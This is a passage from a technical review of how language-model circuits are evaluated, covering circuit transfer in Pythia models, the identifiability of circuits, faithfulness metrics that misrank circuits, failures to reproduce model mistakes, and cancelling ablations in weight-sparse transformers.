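| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band overlap only slightly more than two circuits from different bands do. But the edges added for one band help the other bands almost as much as they help the band they were added for.

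The paper calls the added edges "band-specific", meaning found in only one condition, but that label probably doesn't fit this test. In all five models, the gain from adding them equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit, while the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added set therefore seems to include edges that several bands share, which makes the benefit to other bands less surprising. Even so, a circuit found with one band's words works on the others.

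The researchers compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This is an easy test because random edges rarely form a path. Circuits in Pythia-1.4b contain 2.8% of the model's edges, so a random set of that size would include a particular three-edge path only about once in 45,000 tries. The last column of the table shows a harder comparison, in which the random edges are added to a core that already partly works.

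A circuit can matter more than a random set of components and still not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani found that removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing a random set of the same size. But removing one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did.

**Source-level and edge-level evaluation.** With only its own edges active, the core had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model. The researchers then kept every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one edge in the core, which they call source-level evaluation. Accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99, with an increase of 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b. Like Wang and colleagues' node test, source-level evaluation leaves unselected connections active. Edge-level evaluation shows that the core needs more edges, and that different circuits can supply different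 ones.

### The case for one mechanism

The best evidence that the 75 circuits reflect one mechanism in each model is that they work on one another's inputs. When the researchers swapped test data between circuits from different datasets in the same band, the circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy, although in Pythia-1.4b only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model larger than 70m. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, also transferred well between bands.

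The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position with that of a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as for prompts from the same band. The replacement worked best in the last quarter of the network, where the model has probably already computed the answer. The result shows that the model stores the answer in the same form across bands, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes the answer the same way in each band.

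To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant "copy from the prompt", and another meant "answer from a memorized table". In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This shows that the tests don't find transfer everywhere, but they might still fail to distinguish mechanisms that differ less.

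Agreement on individual prompts is less convincing. In the larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of prompts if each had an accuracy of 0.88, and on 92% if each had an accuracy of 0.96. The observed agreement is about what chance would produce, so the circuits may fail on quite different prompts. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, which could hide bands that use the same edge at different positions.

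The result may not extend to tasks whose prompts vary more. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, only 43 of 136 pairs of same-task variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. For some pairs of IOI variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant in any of the three models. These failures don't prove that each variant has its own mechanism, because an incomplete circuit can also fail to transfer, but they are a reason to test for a single mechanism in each task rather than assume one.

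### Can behaviour single out one circuit?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the standard tests of circuits allow only one explanation of a behaviour. It borrows the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for its parameters.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit in it and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If values above 0.5 count as true, the neuron is an OR gate, but if only values above 1.5 do, it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

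The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues also searched only the final layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. A circuit only had to give the right answers to count as valid, so adding an edge that didn't change those answers produced another valid circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

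They also acknowledge that language models may behave differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports different circuits for the same task in language models, but it defines faithfulness by accuracy, and two circuits can have the same accuracy while failing on different prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. It finds alternative groups less often when the model is confident in its answer, so the toy results may exaggerate the problem for behaviours a model performs reliably.

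### Requiring completeness or accepting several circuits

One way to choose among multiple valid circuits is to require more than faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. Completeness can also narrow the choice when a component has a backup. In an example from a blog post by Niels and Iván, a circuit is faithful if it includes either the component or its backup, but complete only if it includes both.

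Completeness doesn't always single out one circuit. In another of their examples, component A performs the whole task and two other components always output −1 and +1. Both {A} and the full set of three satisfy Wang and colleagues' definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Requiring subset-minimality would exclude the larger circuit, because the −1 and +1 components cancel out and can be removed together.

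Even that is not enough in the six-component XOR network discussed earlier. The circuit v₁ and the circuit made of v₂ and v₄ are both faithful and subset-minimal, yet they share no components. Both are also complete, because the components outside each circuit cancel to 0, and removing any K from both the circuit and the model therefore leaves their outputs equal. Choosing the smaller circuit would select v₁, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

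The other reply is to accept several valid explanations and judge each by how well it suits its intended use. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. Any faithful circuit may be enough to predict a model's answers, but not to disable the behaviour.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs find. This removes edges that a single run finds by chance, and it raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But it can also discard real parts of the mechanism. If a model has three interchangeable routes and each run finds a different one, no edge specific to one route appears in most runs, so the combined circuit leaves out all three routes.

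## When faithfulness prefers the worse of two circuits

Repeated runs of a search often return different circuits, and a researcher who needs only one will probably choose the most faithful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, tests whether this is a good way to choose. It compares pairs of circuits of exactly equal size, since a larger circuit usually has an advantage, and checks whether the more faithful one also matches the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

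Each circuit gets two scores:

- F is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts. This is minus the KL divergence from the full model, so higher is better. F can use resample, mean or zero ablation.
- Q is the percentage of its answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, including the model's mistakes. Q always uses resample ablation.

Faithfulness misranks two circuits if the better one gets the lower faithfulness score. Suppose faithfulness is measured by KL divergence, where lower is more faithful. Circuit B matches 96% of the model's answers and has a divergence of 0.30, while circuit W matches 93% and has a divergence of 0.25. A researcher who chooses by faithfulness picks W and loses 3 percentage points of agreement with the model.

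### Edited circuits

The researchers first made the circuits themselves, so that no search method could affect the result. For each of fourteen tasks, they replaced some parts of the reference circuit with the same number of parts from outside it. The swaps ranged from a single part to 75% of the circuit. Four tasks have published circuits in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym. In Acronym, GPT-2 small supplies the letters of an acronym. The other ten tasks use InterpBench models with built-in circuits.

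Q does reflect the damage from these swaps. The published IOI circuit matches 99.0% of the model's answers. The average falls to 94.7% with 5% of its edges swapped and to 53.0% with half swapped, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that F misranks.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
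| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 0.7 to 16.3 | 1.1 to 21.6 | 8.4 to 70.2 |

On Greater-Than, F under zero ablation identifies the better of two circuits less often than chance, and some of its errors are serious. For this task only, Q is the share of answers that name a later year, whether or not they match the model's. The 30 circuits with half their edges swapped had an average Q of 56%, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit, yet 26 of them had a higher F under zero ablation.

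Under zero ablation, replacing KL divergence with logit difference lowers the misranking rate from 53% to 25% on Greater-Than but raises it from 20% to 79% on IOI. However, the researchers count a larger logit difference as better without comparing it with the full model's, so a circuit can rank higher by overshooting the full model's value.

### Discovered circuits

The researchers then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a method that learns a mask over edges, 30 times each on every task. They cut every result to the size of the reference circuit and compared circuits from the same method. These are the percentages of misranked pairs on the four tasks with pretrained models:

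| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Across all four methods, the rate under resampling is 18.0% for pretrained models and 8.7% for InterpBench models. Part of this difference comes from pairs of circuits with the same Q, which F can't misrank but which still count in the total. These ties are more common in InterpBench. Without them, the rates are about 21% and 14%.

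Most of the mistakes under resampling reduce agreement only slightly. The next table covers the pretrained models. Its last column gives the share of all pairs in which choosing the circuit with the better F lowers agreement by at least 5 points.

| Circuits | Ablation used for F | Pairs misranked | Median loss, in points | Misranked with a loss of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Resample | 5.7% | 1.00 | 0.7% |
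| Edited | Mean | 15.5% | 3.00 | 5.9% |
| Edited | Zero | 32.1% | 14.11 | 21.0% |
| Discovered | Resample | 18.0% | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| Discovered | Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 | 2.6% |
| Discovered | Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 | 9.5% |

Discovered circuits have the higher rate under resampling probably because they are closer in quality and so easier to rank in the wrong order. Each prompt runs with replacement values from three other prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.67 points is 2 answers out of 300. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse a gap that small, but the published rates count every gap beyond rounding error. A useful baseline would be how often ranking the circuits by agreement on the validation prompts gives the wrong order on the test prompts, but the researchers don't report one.

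On Docstring, even the better circuit is usually poor. The published circuit matches only 34% of the model's answers, and the averages for the four search methods range from 28% to 37%.

### Reasons for the two scores to disagree

F and Q measure different things, and this alone can cause misrankings. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 51%, so its KL divergence from the model is only 0.0008, but its top answer is "John" instead of "Mary". Another circuit gives "Mary" 95% and "John" 5%, so its divergence is 0.80, but its top answer matches the model's. The first circuit scores better on F and the second scores better on Q. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but they did not try agreement itself as the validation score, so their results can't show how many misrankings this difference explains.

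The rates may also be higher under mean and zero ablation because Q always uses resampling, which gives an advantage to an F that also uses it. If Q used zero ablation, resampling might appear to be the unreliable method. The increase from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that the two ablations rank circuits very differently, but not which ranking is right.

The researchers justify Q by pointing out that the built-in InterpBench circuits score at least 97% on it. This is weak support for resampling in particular, because Gupta and colleagues trained those models so that their answers don't change under resampling. The steady decline in Q as the researchers swapped out more of the IOI circuit is better evidence.

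### Context distortion

The researchers attribute the misrankings partly to what they call context distortion. Ablating the complement also changes the inputs to components inside the circuit, so those components compute something they would not compute in the full model. A circuit can therefore score well because it still works with the replacement values.

For example, suppose component V passes on its whole signal when S, a component outside the circuit, has its usual value, and passes on nothing when S is 0. Component U always passes on 60% of the same signal. If S has nearly the same value on every prompt, resampling barely changes it, so a circuit with V comes closer to the full model than one with U. Zero ablation sets S to 0, so V passes on nothing and the circuit with U scores higher. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a researcher could reasonably say that a circuit with V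 but without S is incomplete because V depends on S.

To test their explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered or reference circuits. Each pair had a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points, with an average of 3.36, and F had to misrank it on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored part of the context:

1. Group the connections that either circuit leaves out by the node that receives them.
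2. Pick some of the groups at random. In both circuits, wherever these connections are missing, replace the ablated values with the full model's values on the same prompt.
3. Check whether the circuit with the higher original Q now has the higher F on the validation prompts, and then on the test prompts.

This reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the missing inputs of a single node.

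The 96% is hard to interpret because each case got up to 50 attempts, ten at each of five restoration levels from 80% of the groups down to 5%. If each random restoration independently had a 6% chance of reversing the ranking, about 95 of 100 cases would have at least one reversal. The real chance must have been higher at the 80% level, where ten attempts were enough to produce a reversal in 92 cases. But restoring that much makes both circuits behave almost like the full model, so their ranking may depend on small remaining differences.

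Checking on the test prompts rules out a restoration that works only on the prompts used to find it. It doesn't show that misranked pairs are easier to reverse than other pairs. The researchers say they ran no matched random controls. One option would be to run the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs. If it reversed nearly as many of those, the 96 reversals would be weak evidence about the cause.

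Distortion alone can't explain why F and Q disagree in the half of the selected cases where F used resampling. In those cases, both scores measure the same circuits on the test prompts under the same kind of ablation, so both are subject to the same distortion. The experiment does show that the inputs to one node can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful.

### Answers the model gets wrong

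High agreement can also hide a systematic failure. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit could match 99.1% of its answers without reproducing a single mistake. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore measured agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. These are their results for IOI under mean ablation:

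| Circuit | Normalized faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The three automated searches were all optimized to match the model's whole output distribution, with no reward for the correct answer. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of the model's edges, misses more than half of the mistakes.

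Good CPR and CMD scores don't rule out the same problem. For ARC Challenge in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.055, both close to ideal. Its circuit with 1% of the edges gave the model's answer on 80.3% of the questions the model got right, but on only 54.4% of those the model got wrong. CPR and CMD can hide this gap because they average over prompts and give such a small circuit very little weight. The model was wrong on 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit, so mistakes can't have been too rare for the search to detect.

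Some of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each mistake with a correct answer that had a similar margin over the runner-up. For ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1 8B, this removed the gap for the circuit with 2% of the edges, as agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for mistakes. But for ARC Easy in Gemma, where the CMD is only 0.039, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges. On IOI, the hand-built circuit still matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers but 14.8% of the mistakes.

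Docstring is an exception. Under mean ablation, its EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers.

Giving the model's mistakes more weight in the search helped only partly. When mistakes made up half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on mistakes but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. Since the model is nearly always right on this task, the new circuit matches it less often overall.

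Restoring missing heads worked much better. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the hand-built IOI circuit, choosing them for their effect on the model's mistakes. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on mistakes and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. Random additions with a similar structure reached between 17% and 41% on the mistakes, and adding a constant bias towards the repeated name reached 20%. The chosen heads therefore probably carry something specific to the mistakes, although the circuit now has more than three times as many parts.

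The object in the sentence also helps determine when GPT-2 small picks the wrong person, an influence that the published explanation leaves out. In prompts such as "Courtney gave a bone to", the researchers replaced what the added heads read from "bone" with what they would read from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the larger circuit had reproduced a mistake that the smaller one had not.

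### Ablations that cancel

A search can also produce a circuit that performs the task in a way the model doesn't. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with nearly all their weights at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it with every other node fixed at its mean activation. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to inflate a circuit's performance, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for ablations chosen at random, but a search can pick out the rare combinations that help.

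*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives evidence of this from small two-layer models trained on simple stories. Its author repeated the pruning and found several problems:

- **A nonsense task.** The circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".
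- **A missing attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attends mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and still works, because the remaining nodes respond almost only to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.
- **The wrong rule.** In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. The author pruned on prompts with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite gender to the second name also works. Many of the 77 successful runs found only that shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts.

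The last result is the most damaging, because the circuits had passed the test used to find them but behaved quite unlike the model on slightly different prompts. However, the author used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and suggests that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The experiments therefore show that this kind of search can produce circuits with these faults, but they don't prove that the original circuits have them.

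A commenter on the post had seen similar results in other work and explains them by cancellation between the ablated nodes. Suppose node A adds 4 to the logit difference, node B subtracts 4 and node C adds 3. A circuit containing only C matches the full model exactly, although A and B both have larger effects than C.

| Components ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A and B | 3 |
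| A only | −1 |
| B only | 7 |

The commenter proposes keeping the circuit intact and ablating only some of the other components, rather than the whole complement at once. These components are chosen at random or by an adversary that looks for the most harmful choice. In the example, an adversary would ablate A alone, and the model would then give the wrong answer. A random test would also reveal the problem if the researcher averages the sizes of the errors. Averaging the four logit differences would hide it, because they average exactly 3, but their average distance from 3 is 2.

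An adversary that can choose separate ablations for each prompt could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts.

Researchers have used both versions to break a model's weights into simpler parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) ablates by random amounts the parts that a prompt doesn't need. A later method from the interpretability company Goodfire, announced in the post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also requires a 67-million-parameter language model to keep its output when an adversary chooses the ablations. The post says that other methods often ablate at random without an adversary, or look for the largest set of nodes they can remove. Both decomposition methods test parts of weight matrices, so their results don't show how the IOI circuit or the weight-sparse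 circuits would fare against an adversary.
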